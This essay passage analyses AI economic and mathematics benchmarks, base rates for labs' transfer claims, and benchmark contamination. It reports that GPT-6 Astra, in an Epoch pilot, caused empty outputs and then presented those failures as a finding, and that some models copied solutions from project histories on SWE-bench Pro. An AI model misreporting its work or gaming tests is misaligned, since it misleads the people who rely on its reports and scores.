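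Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed through the freelance site Upwork, each with the original brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

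| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs, reports |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators |
| What counts as success | Win or tie against a professional's work | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
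| Score of GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.5% |

Scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have risen since. OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists 41.3% on that index for the model, compared with 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the new record to November 9 and stresses that it doesn't mean AI can take 41.3% of jobs.

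The type of output affects models' results on the index more than the length of the project does. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length doesn't explain why the index is so much harder. Early successes were mostly in audio, simple images, report writing and data retrieval. When the first models failed, the work looked amateurish in 45.6% of cases and was incomplete in 35.7%. One brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked like a beginner's work.

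To make a ring like that, a model has to operate design software and notice when the result looks wrong. GDPval requires much less of this, since a legal brief is only text.

Part of the rise on the index came from a better setup rather than better models. The first models had a budget of $30 per project. By July, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it improved. The higher score is still fair, because a business would use such a setup too.

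The evaluators have to be human, at least for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. For one job, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply a realistic picture of it. The model made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D design was malformed, which a judge can only discover by opening the design file. The problem is milder for OpenAI's GDPval, whose automated grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

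Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for even a perfect score to show that AI could do a whole job. For example, the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, instead criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because they think AI will matter most in a few, such as chip design and finance. Focusing on those fields is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but an office manager may care more about ordinary work.

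### An employer tests its own tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It graded the models' work on the points it would check in an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those points on average.

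Despite results that seemed close to success, Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who had to find that mistake might not have saved any time by using the model.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had removed one basic task, making a chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing tasks as models master them keeps the average score down, so 65% understates progress somewhat. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) has since tested those two models and four others, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees.

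On the delivery scale, assistance with office work is at level 3, since people use chatbots for it every day. With the small exception of Epoch's charts, the claim that AI can complete whole projects unaided is at level 1, because the Remote Labor Index uses stored projects that no client was waiting for.

### Whether economic benchmarks predict one another

Leaderboards now list GDPval beside exams such as GPQA, and a buyer might assume that it measures something the exams don't. Zhu (2026) tested that assumption in August in *One Capability or Many?*, using a July 6 copy of one leaderboard. The main analysis covered 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve were economic: GDPval, a test of command-line work, and two tests of multi-step tasks done with software tools.

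Zhu first used factor analysis, which explains many scores with a few hidden quantities, called factors. If models that are good at science questions are also good at everything else, one factor will explain most of the pattern. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it tended to be higher in newer models. By a rule Zhu set in advance, the economic benchmarks didn't form a separate group.

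In the other test, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted each model's score on it from the remaining eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones. Using three underlying quantities instead of one average raised this to 81%.

That improvement is small, though probably not due to chance. It disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, which fitted the data less well. The improvement was about as large for the eight non-economic benchmarks. So the leaderboard contains slightly more information than one overall score, but there is little sign of a separate ability for economic work.

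A lab that expects a model with high exam scores to do well on GDPval is therefore probably right. Zhu's test doesn't quite prove this, because the eleven other benchmarks always included three economic ones. But the economic benchmarks were almost as closely related to the exams as to one another. It is harder to infer from a GDPval score how well a model will work for a client or an employer, and Zhu says the leaderboard can't test that inference.

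A high correlation also shows only that two tests rank models in a similar order. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models almost as people did, but it overstated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold. Benchmarks seem decent for choosing which model to buy but poor for predicting how much of the work it will finish.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. DeepMind wrote that such systems would become invaluable tools for mathematicians.

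Success on olympiad problems did carry over to research mathematics, though there were good reasons to doubt that it would. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, while a research problem may have no solution that anyone could reach. The hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, contains problems that can take specialists weeks. In autumn 2025, the best models solved fewer than one in five of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% and has already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

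The largest results came at the end of 2026. In November, AI was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that settles how fast anyone can multiply large matrices. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to an account by Andreas Maier, OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n to the power 9/4 is a billion, though the true number of steps also depends on constant factors, which can be large.

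On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument, researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This transfer claim has been borne out at level 4. At that level, it is usually hard to find out what would have happened without the system. In mathematics, people's many years of failed attempts provide a good comparison.

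### Why mathematics was fastest

An Olympiad solution and a mathematics research paper both contain a proof, so the benchmark was already a small version of the job. Once a proof has passed a proof checker, its correctness also doesn't depend on the lighting in a clinic, a nurse's patience or a software maintainer's opinion about style.

Programming has automatic checks too, which is probably why it comes second. But METR's reviewers showed that tests cover only part of what a maintainer wants. Most freelance projects have no reliable automatic check.

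Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. A lab can have a model try a thousand open problems, discard 990 bad attempts and publish ten theorems, and the result is still impressive. A freelancer who delivered only ten good projects out of a thousand would lose clients. The results in mathematics therefore show what models can do at their best, while the Remote Labor Index measures how often they succeed on a given job. A model could excel by the first measure and still be unreliable at everyday work, which is roughly what Epoch found with GPT-6 Astra.

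### Sceptical forecasts that were wrong

In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, put it at at least 16%. An AI did win gold by then, so higher forecasts would have been more accurate, although one event can't prove that 8% was wrong.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reviewed some of FrontierMath's hardest questions in November 2024 and expected that AI would need at least several more years to solve them. Within two years, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, an even harder set that Epoch had since added. Expertise in the target domain was evidently not enough to forecast how fast AI would improve there.

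The 2025 METR trial and the first results of the Remote Labor Index were accurate at the time, but people who treated them as lasting limits were wrong. The developers in the METR trial had been 19% slower with AI, but were probably faster with it by the end of 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months.

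## Turning the record into a base rate

Terence Tao misjudged how fast AI would improve even at mathematics. Someone without his expertise may do better to start from a base rate, the share of earlier transfer claims that came true.

The table below has a row for each domain where a developer, after a famous win, said it planned or at least hoped to apply its methods. If a developer ran several projects in one domain, the row gives the best result. OpenAI named no field for its Dota methods, so it gets a single row. A claim is "specific" if the developer promised a particular product or date, and "hedged" otherwise. Years run from the announcement to the end of 2026.

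| Domain | Claim | Route | Level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Blue* | | | | |
| Drug development | Specific | New system | 3 | 29 |
| Data mining and finance | Hedged | Older technology | 3 | 29 |
| Weather | Hedged | Older technology | 2, perhaps 3 | 29 |
| *Watson* | | | | |
| Diagnosis | Specific | Method adapted | 1 | 15 |
| Cancer advice | Specific | Method adapted | 3 | 14 |
| Tumour genetics | Specific | New system | 3 | 11 |
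| Diabetes | Specific | New system | 3, perhaps 4 | 11 |
| Finance | Hedged | New system | 3 | 15 |
| Law | Hedged | Method adapted | 3 | 15 |
| Academia | Hedged | Method adapted | 2, perhaps 3 | 15 |
| Customer support | Hedged | Method adapted | 3 | 16 |
| *AlphaGo* | | | | |
| Kidney injury | Specific | Money and reputation | 3, perhaps 4 | 9 |
| Eye disease | Specific | New system | 2 | 8 |
| Breast screening | Specific | New system | 2 | 6 |
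| Energy | Specific | New system | 4 | 10 |
| Protein shapes | Hedged | New system | 3, perhaps 4 | 9 |
| New medicines | Specific | New system | 1 | 9 |
| New materials | Hedged | New system | 1, perhaps 2 | 9 |
| *Libratus and Pluribus* | | | | |
| Military planning | Hedged | Method adapted | 0, perhaps 3 | 9 |
| Treatment planning | Hedged | New system | 1 | 9 |
| Negotiation | Hedged | None found | 0 | 9 |
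| Cybersecurity and fraud | Hedged | None found | 0 | 9 |
| Finance | Hedged | Another developer's system | 3 | 9 |
| *OpenAI Five* | | | | |
| Any use outside games | Hedged | Older technology | 3 | 8 |
| *AlphaStar* | | | | |
| Weather | Hedged | New system | 3 | 7 |
| Climate | Hedged | New system | 1 | 7 |
| Language | Hedged | New system | 3 | 7 |
| *Cicero* | | | | |
| Assistants that teach | Hedged | New system | 3 | 4 |
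| Game characters | Hedged | Another developer's system | 3 | 4 |

Of the 29 domains, 21 (72%) reached at least a field test, 17 (59%) reached routine use, and one (3%) showed a measured benefit. Counting every "perhaps" as a yes raises these numbers to 23, 20 and four.

Energy has the only 4, but it is just partly a fulfilled forecast, because DeepMind had already tested its cooling system by the time Hassabis and Silver named energy in May 2017.

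Level 4 is rare partly because developers have little reason to measure benefits once a product is on sale. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on medical AI, told STAT in the investigation republished by Scientific American that a trial of Watson for Oncology was too risky for IBM, because a marginal result would be bad news for the whole company. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. But the benefit of better cancer advice might not show for years, whereas a parachute's benefit is obvious. The 3% is therefore a rate of demonstrated benefit, and the true rate is probably higher.

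### What did the work

| Route | Domains | Level 2 or higher | Level 3 or higher | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winning system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its method or software, adapted | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Technology older than the win | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New system, same organisation or a partner | 15 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Another developer's system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Money and reputation only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
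| None found | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody used a winning system unchanged in any announced domain. Deep Blue came closest, because businesses ran the same kind of computer without the chess chips.

New systems reached routine use in nine of the 29 domains (31%). Adapted versions of the winning method did so in three (10%), all of them Watson's: cancer advice, law and customer support.

So a prediction that AI will be in routine use in a field has been right 59% of the time, while a prediction that people will use the contest-winning method has been right only 10% of the time. Labs' announcements tend not to distinguish between the two. The 10% is slightly unfair to DeepMind because it leaves out video compression and sorting, where DeepMind used AlphaGo's method without having promised to. Counting all four of its unannounced algorithm projects raises the share to five of 33, or 15%.

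### From a share to an estimate

A raw share is a bad forecast when the count is small. If none of three past claims came true, the share is 0%, but nobody should conclude that the fourth is impossible. A standard remedy, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to estimate the chance of the next delivery as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past claims and k the number delivered. None of three gives 1/5, or 20%. With no past claims at all, it gives 1/2.

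The formula comes from treating the unknown delivery rate as a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each claim is another random point on the line, and it counts as delivered if it lands to the left of the mark. After n claims, the mark and the claims make n + 1 points, which divide the line into n + 2 gaps. If we know only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If k claims were delivered, k + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the mark.

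For routine use, the estimate is 18/31, or 58%. Under the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 41% and 75%. The estimate is 71% (54% to 85%) for a field test and 6% (1% to 17%) for a measured benefit.

The formula assumes that nothing distinguishes the next claim from the earlier ones. Laplace used it to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should consider it far more likely than the formula implies.

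### How much the answer moves

The estimates below are for level 3, routine use, unless the row says otherwise.

| What is counted | Delivered | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced domains | 17 of 29 | 58% | 41–75% |
| Domains, with every "perhaps" granted | 20 of 29 | 68% | 51–83% |
| Domains where the use has not ended | 13 of 29 | 45% | 28–63% |
| Domains reached by adapting the winning method | 3 of 29 | 13% | 4–27% |
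| Single projects | 18 of 34 | 53% | 37–69% |
| Developers with at least one success | 5 of 5 | 86% | 54–100% |
| Developers that succeeded in over half their domains | 3 of 5 | 57% | 22–88% |
| Specific claims only | 6 of 10 | 58% | 31–83% |
| Specific claims that reached the level promised | 4 of 10 | 42% | 17–69% |
| Claims at least ten years old | 9 of 12 | 71% | 46–91% |

Four of the successes didn't last. IBM discontinued Watson for Oncology and, at the end of 2020, Watson for Genomics, according to Lohr. Google shut down Streams, and the legal start-up ROSS closed in 2021. Without those four, the estimate falls from 58% to 45%. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to build its work around a new product.

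Counting individual projects instead of domains lowers the estimate only a little, because the 34 projects include just five of Watson's health projects, three of which reached routine use. IBM announced almost 50, and most came to nothing. Replacing the five with 50 would lower the estimate to 23% if only the same three reached routine use, or to 49% if 24 did, the highest number consistent with most coming to nothing. When a company announces many projects in one field, counting by domain hides nearly all the failures.

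Counting by developer has the opposite effect. All five developers had at least one announced domain reach routine use, though in the Carnegie Mellon poker team's case the software in use was a rival's. A large lab with a dozen ideas will usually have at least one succeed, so this count is weak evidence about whether any particular idea will.

#### Dropping the hedged claims

Claims that named a specific product reached routine use about as often as hedged ones, at six of 10 compared with 11 of 19. Hedged claims are easier to satisfy, because almost any later product in the field counts. Measured against what readers had reason to expect, only four of the 10 specific claims succeeded, and the one about kidney injury did so with an app that contained no AI.

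Claims can also be hard to classify as specific or hedged. In its press release with Nuance, IBM (2011) hedged by calling the Watson deal a research agreement and saying that the technology "can assist" doctors, but it also gave a deadline for the first products, which makes the claim specific.

Protein folding is harder to classify because sources differ on how confident the claim was. During the 2016 Go match, according to Fortune (2020), Hassabis told Silver, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," while a film crew followed them. In October 2017, DeepMind (2017) wrote only that breakthroughs might follow "if similar techniques can be applied" to such problems. Nextgov, covering the same announcement, reported that the company said the algorithm could now be applied to real-world problems. The table uses DeepMind's published wording, so dropping hedged claims excludes AlphaFold,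 the most celebrated success in the record. Including it raises the estimate for specific claims from 58% to 62%.

#### Claims that still have time

DeepMind's eye and breast systems each took six or seven years to get from a result on stored data to a published field test, so it may be too early to call a nine-year-old claim a failure. But excluding the claims that are less than ten years old and haven't reached routine use would make the estimate too high, because it would keep the recent claims that succeeded quickly and drop the rest. That would leave 17 successes in 20 and an estimate of 82%.

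The fair version of the base rate excludes every claim less than ten years old, regardless of outcome. Nine of the remaining 12 reached routine use, for an estimate of 71%. But 11 of those 12 are IBM's, so the estimate mostly reflects IBM's record.

### Five developers and many shared causes

All these intervals are too narrow because they treat the 29 domains as independent, though IBM accounts for 11 of them and DeepMind for 10. A single decision at one company can cause several of its claims to fail. Watson's medical projects had the same management as well as the same trouble with messy records, and many of the IBM managers and scientists who spoke to Lohr traced the trouble to an early preference for big, difficult projects that would bring both acclaim and revenue.

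Survey researchers roughly correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of the group that a typical case belongs to and r is how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Here m is about 8.7, because the typical domain shares its developer with nearly eight others. Nobody knows r, but if we guess 0.3, the 29 domains contain about as much information as nine independent ones. Treating the record as five deliveries in nine widens the interval from 41–75% to 26–81%.

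Choosing famous systems causes a different problem, which adding more famous systems would not fix. Suppose labs make 100 transfer claims after benchmark wins, and 20 come true. If people remember half of the claims that came true and a tenth of the others, they will remember 10 successes and 8 failures. They will then estimate a success rate of 56%, when the real rate is 20%.

Developers' own histories have this slant. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reviews ten years of AlphaGo's influence and describes successes with proteins, mathematics and algorithms. It does not mention new materials, one of the three goals DeepMind named in May 2017.

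Fame can also bias the count downwards. Reporters investigated Watson for Oncology because the quiz show had made Watson famous, and a less famous product with the same faults might have kept a better reputation. The count may miss successes in defence or fraud prevention because they are secret. On balance, it probably makes the labs look more reliable than they are, since every developer here was rich or well connected enough to keep trying for years, unlike most groups that top a leaderboard.

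### The case for starting from past cases

The best reason to use the count despite its defects comes from research on planning. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, found that rail projects on average cost 44.7% more than forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. If bad data or crude models were to blame, overestimates and underestimates should have roughly cancelled out. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration by people who want their project funded, and an AI lab might plausibly be prone to both.

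The remedy is reference class forecasting. A forecaster finds similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and then places the new project within it. The forecaster considers the new project's details last, because people get carried away by them.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. Members of the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an optimistic estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

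In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of that forecast "surely a fluke" and claimed only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Even a rough estimate would help with AI claims, because a reader who starts from 58% will neither treat an announcement as settled nor dismiss it as hype.

### The case that the choice of class decides the answer

Suppose a lab whose model has just won a mathematics contest says that the model will design better batteries. The estimated chance that it will reach routine use for this is 58% if the reference class is every announced domain. It is 50% if the class is DeepMind's four scientific goals (energy, proteins, medicines and materials), two of which reached routine use. It is 33% if only the claim about materials counts, and 13% if the question is whether the method that won the contest will be the one used.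 None of these classes is absurd, so the lab's admirers and critics can each choose one that supports their view.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify much looser reasoning. Kokotajlo holds that a proper reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases. Anything less is an analogy, which may still be useful but deserves less trust. Kokotajlo would rather people say exactly what they did than call it an "outside view", the usual name for this style of forecasting. One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term.

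By Kokotajlo's standard, 29 domains from five developers are closer to an analogy than to a reference class like Flyvbjerg's railway projects. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies, and that reference class forecasting may miss outcomes with no precedent.

But ignoring the record doesn't avoid the problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every major account of probability, including the view that a probability is just a person's degree of belief. Someone who puts the battery claim at 80% "on its merits" has also put it in a class, perhaps claims from brilliant labs, without counting how the others in that class turned out. The sensible response is to state the class, try two or three others, and distrust any conclusion that holds in only one. The finding that AI reached routine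 use in roughly half of the announced domains holds under most of the changes tried above. The 6% figure for measured benefit is less certain, because counting the doubtful cases as successes raises it to 16%.

### Do general-purpose models make the old record obsolete?

The strongest objection to these base rates is that they come from specialised systems. Developers had to adapt or rebuild something for nearly every domain, which took years and often failed. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a modern language model can answer medical questions, fix programs and draft contracts without being rebuilt for each task. If rebuilding was the main obstacle to transfer, that obstacle is gone, and the old record is a poor guide to how well general systems will transfer.

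There is good support for this. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems. Zhu's leaderboard analysis also suggests that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Progress has also been much faster. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than tenfold in about a year, while DeepMind's eye system took seven years to get a published field test.

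The old record can be compared with seven uses of language models that people have studied closely enough to score:

| Use of language models | Level |
|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 4 |
| Programming | 3, probably 4 for many people |
| Help with office work | 3 |
| Health advice to the public | 3 |
| Support for Kenyan clinical officers | 2 |
| Interviews before a specialist visit | 2 |
| Whole freelance projects | 1 |

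Four of the seven reached routine use, which gives an estimate of 56%, almost the same as the old 58%. The match may be a coincidence, because the interval from so few cases is wide (24% to 84%) and researchers chose these uses because they were interesting. The routes to routine use are very different, though. The Kenyan clinics connected GPT-4o to their records software instead of building a diagnostic system, and people who ask a chatbot about a headache use the same model that writes their emails. The general models also reached routine use within about four years of ChatGPT's release.

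Two things weaken the objection. First, developers also called earlier systems general. Hassabis told Nextgov in 2017 that AlphaGo was "a big step for us towards building general purpose learning algorithms", and IBM suggested, in Lohr's account, that Watson's potential uses were boundless. The word fits today's models far better, because people can test their generality by asking them something new. Second, Hassabis expects future general systems to use specialised tools. His example is a model that uses AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure, and somebody still has to build and check AlphaFold.

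The bigger weakness is that rebuilding was only one of the obstacles. The models that Bean and colleagues tested did very well on their own, but people who used them did no better than people without them. That study didn't require building a new system, yet most of the benefit was lost in the interaction between the person and the model. The clinical officers in Kenya often did not follow good advice. Making a model more general doesn't fix a blurry photograph or get a busy doctor to read an alert, and those problems seem much the same as they were for older medical software.

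It is fair to put a new case in an old class if it differs from the past cases no more than they differed from one another. General models easily meet this test for what happens after people start using them, but not for how the technology reaches a new field. The old base rate is therefore probably too low for claims that a general model will reach a field test or routine use, and it certainly overstates how long either will take. There is much less reason to raise the rate for measured benefit. Research mathematics is the only one of the seven uses firmly at level 4, and there a computer can check the finished product.

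## Adjusting the base rate: signs for and against delivery

The 58% base rate for routine use is the same for a claim about proteins as for a claim about cancer care. The two claims differ in ways a reader can check on the day of the announcement, and those differences should change the estimate.

### What makes a problem suitable

Hassabis's Nobel lecture slides, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), list DeepMind's three criteria for choosing problems: an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The objective is a number that shows how good an answer is. The program learns from the data or the simulator which answers are plausible, then searches among those for the one that scores best.

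The AI successes in earlier sections also had an easy way to check that the answer did what the lab had promised, and the three criteria don't cover this. GNoME met all three criteria but lacked such a check. Its search space was vast, its objective was a low calculated energy, and it learned from about 48,000 known stable materials, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). But a low calculated energy doesn't make a material useful, and Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, agrees that chemists still have to make and test the candidates.

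The table compares four problems. The sizes of the search spaces and the number of known protein structures come from an interview in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

| | Go | Protein structure | Proving theorems | Cancer care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10¹⁷⁰ positions | 10³⁰⁰ shapes for an average protein | Unlimited | Very many mixtures of drugs, doses and timings |
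| Objective | Win the game | Match the real shape | Prove the stated theorem | Disputed: longer life, fewer side effects, lower cost |
| Data or simulator | The rules are a perfect simulator | About 150,000 known structures | Existing proofs, and endless practice with a proof checker | Patchy records, no good simulator |
| Checking an answer | Instant | Slow and expensive, but laboratories had already done it many times | Fast, by computer | Takes years, and needs patients |

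The first row is nearly useless for forecasting, because cancer care, like Go, has an enormous number of possible answers. That is a reason to want a computer's help, but it doesn't make the help any more likely to work. The other rows separate the problems better. For example, a Go program gets the result of every game it plays, while a hospital's records show how patients did on the treatment they received but not how the same patients would have done on another.

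Hassabis says that "a lot of problems" fit the criteria, and he is probably right, but announcements often cover a larger problem than the one that fits. For example, finding a molecule that binds to a protein fits quite well, but curing a disease with that molecule doesn't, because it requires testing the molecule in people.

A person can do the check. Language models work for writing emails, which have no clear objective, because the sender can read a draft in ten seconds and discard it. The conditions also predict good answers better than they predict sales. Watson for Oncology met only the first condition, but 230 hospitals still used it.

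Even when a problem is suitable, success on a benchmark only supports claims about settings close to that benchmark. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that predictions about deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to both the Earth and the Moon.

### Six warning signs in the announcement

The record suggests eight warning signs. A reader can look for six of them in the announcement and its supporting papers. The other two concern the benchmark itself and take longer to explain.

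The most useful sign is a prospective study, because stored cases leave out bad lighting, unfamiliar scanners and busy staff. The methods section should show that the developer finalized the system before the cases came in. DeepMind's eye system matched leading specialists on stored scans, then couldn't process nearly half of the participants' scans in HERMES. Verb tense is a quick clue, because researchers normally use a conclusion to report what happened. At a radiology conference nine months after the *Jeopardy!* match, van Terheyden (2011) concluded in *Calling Dr. Watson to Radiology* that Watson "will empower and assist radiologists". Van Terheyden worked for Nuance, IBM's partner.

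A system that always agrees with the doctor can't improve the treatment, yet developers sometimes present agreement with experts as a benefit. Watson for Oncology is the clearest case. A claim of benefit is more credible if someone measured survival, errors, time or cost, or worked out who was right when the system and the experts disagreed. Agreement is worth more where experts are reliable but scarce. For example, a clinic without an eye specialist gains a lot from a program that reads eye photographs as a specialist would.

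Undisclosed human labour behind the system is another warning sign. The benchmark measures the machine, but the product also depends on people who cost money and may leave. At Sloan Kettering, doctors supplied judgment that buyers could easily have credited to Watson. A buyer can ask who writes the rules and corrects the output, and what would happen to the advice a year after those people stopped.

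A deadline means little if the claim doesn't include a measurable result. IBM and Nuance's announcement gave no figure for better diagnosis or treatment, so IBM could meet its deadline by releasing what Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* called the "first commercial products", including a tool for an insurer. A reader can test for this problem by trying to write down a result that would prove the claim false on the day of the deadline. If the only such result is that no product has been released, the developer has promised only to launch a product.

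Some target domains give so little feedback that mistakes can go unnoticed for years, so it helps to ask how soon anyone would discover a wrong answer. In a data centre, the electricity meter shows the error the same day, while in cancer care it can take years to appear, and the doctor may never know. Epic's first sepsis model had a related problem because it was trained on poor labels.

Finally, a lab may reuse a winning system's name for a different system, so that the new system's reputation rests on the old one's performance. IBM first used the name "Watson" for a quiz-playing system and later for a range of office software. Readers can check for this by comparing the design and training data in the two systems' papers and asking for the new system's own score. AlphaFold passes this check. Kohli writes that the 2018 version was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful and that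 the team radically rebuilt it, but the rebuilt version was tested at CASP under the same blind conditions and has its own result.

### Leaked questions and training to the test

Language models learn from text gathered across the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can raise a model's score without improving its understanding of the subject, just as seeing an exam paper in advance raises a pupil's mark.

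OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had been trained on this programming benchmark's tasks or solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

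Leaks matter most when a test is also unfair. One task required adding an "edit_only" option that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later version of the software had such an option. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and passing one of those is better evidence of memory than of skill.

Engineers also audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark). Unfair tests lower scores and leaks raise them, and nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

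A model can also find the answers while taking a benchmark. SWE-bench Pro was meant to be the cleaner replacement, but the evaluator Artificial Analysis dropped it from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A lab can fit a model to a benchmark without any questions leaking into the training data, by choosing the version that scores highest. Suppose a lab has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of all possible questions right. On a benchmark of 500 questions, luck typically moves a score by about two points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score around 74%, and the lab will announce that one. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller. Bean and colleagues,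 in their review of 445 benchmarks, warn that a whole field can fit its methods to a popular benchmark in the same way when researchers keep whichever ones raise the score.

Labs have strong reasons to seek high benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The paper reviews about 110 papers chosen because they criticise benchmarks, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

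The best check for leaked test questions is to use questions the developer could not have seen, either because the examiners keep them private or because they wrote them after the model's training ended. A much lower score on these than on the original questions suggests a leak. Bean and colleagues cite such a drop for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Training for a test does no harm when the test matches the real task. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structures, which is both the task CASP tests and what biologists wanted.

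### Tests that measure something else

The remaining sign is a benchmark that doesn't measure the ability it's named after. Nobody has a percentage for how often this happens, but two studies give some idea.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so some of the published rankings may be due to chance. A little under half of the papers gave no evidence of construct validity, though some of their benchmarks may still be sound. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

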